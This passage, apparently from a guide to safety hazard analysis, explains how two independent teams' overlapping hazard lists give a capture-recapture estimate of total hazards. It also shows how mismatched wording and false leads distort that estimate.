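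Other mistakes raise the estimate. If the scorers fail to recognise five of the ten shared hazards because the teams worded them differently, the estimate becomes 22 × 15 ÷ 5 = 66. When Tetteh and colleagues compared analyses from different models, their tool at first reported 100 per cent disagreement because the models used different names for the same controllers. Matching by shared words raised agreement, and matching by meaning raised it by a further 43 to 61 percentage points.

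False leads also inflate the estimate. If four of team A's hazards aren't real and team B didn't list them, the correct calculation is 18 × 15 ÷ 10 = 27. The scorers should remove false leads and agree on what counts as the same hazard before they calculate the estimate.

Shared guide words would have less effect if the teams used different methods. One team could do a HAZOP while the other works in its usual way, and they should not see each other's lists or use the same model's draft. Hazards that are hard to find by any method would still make the estimate too low, so a team that has found six more hazards should not assume it has found them all.
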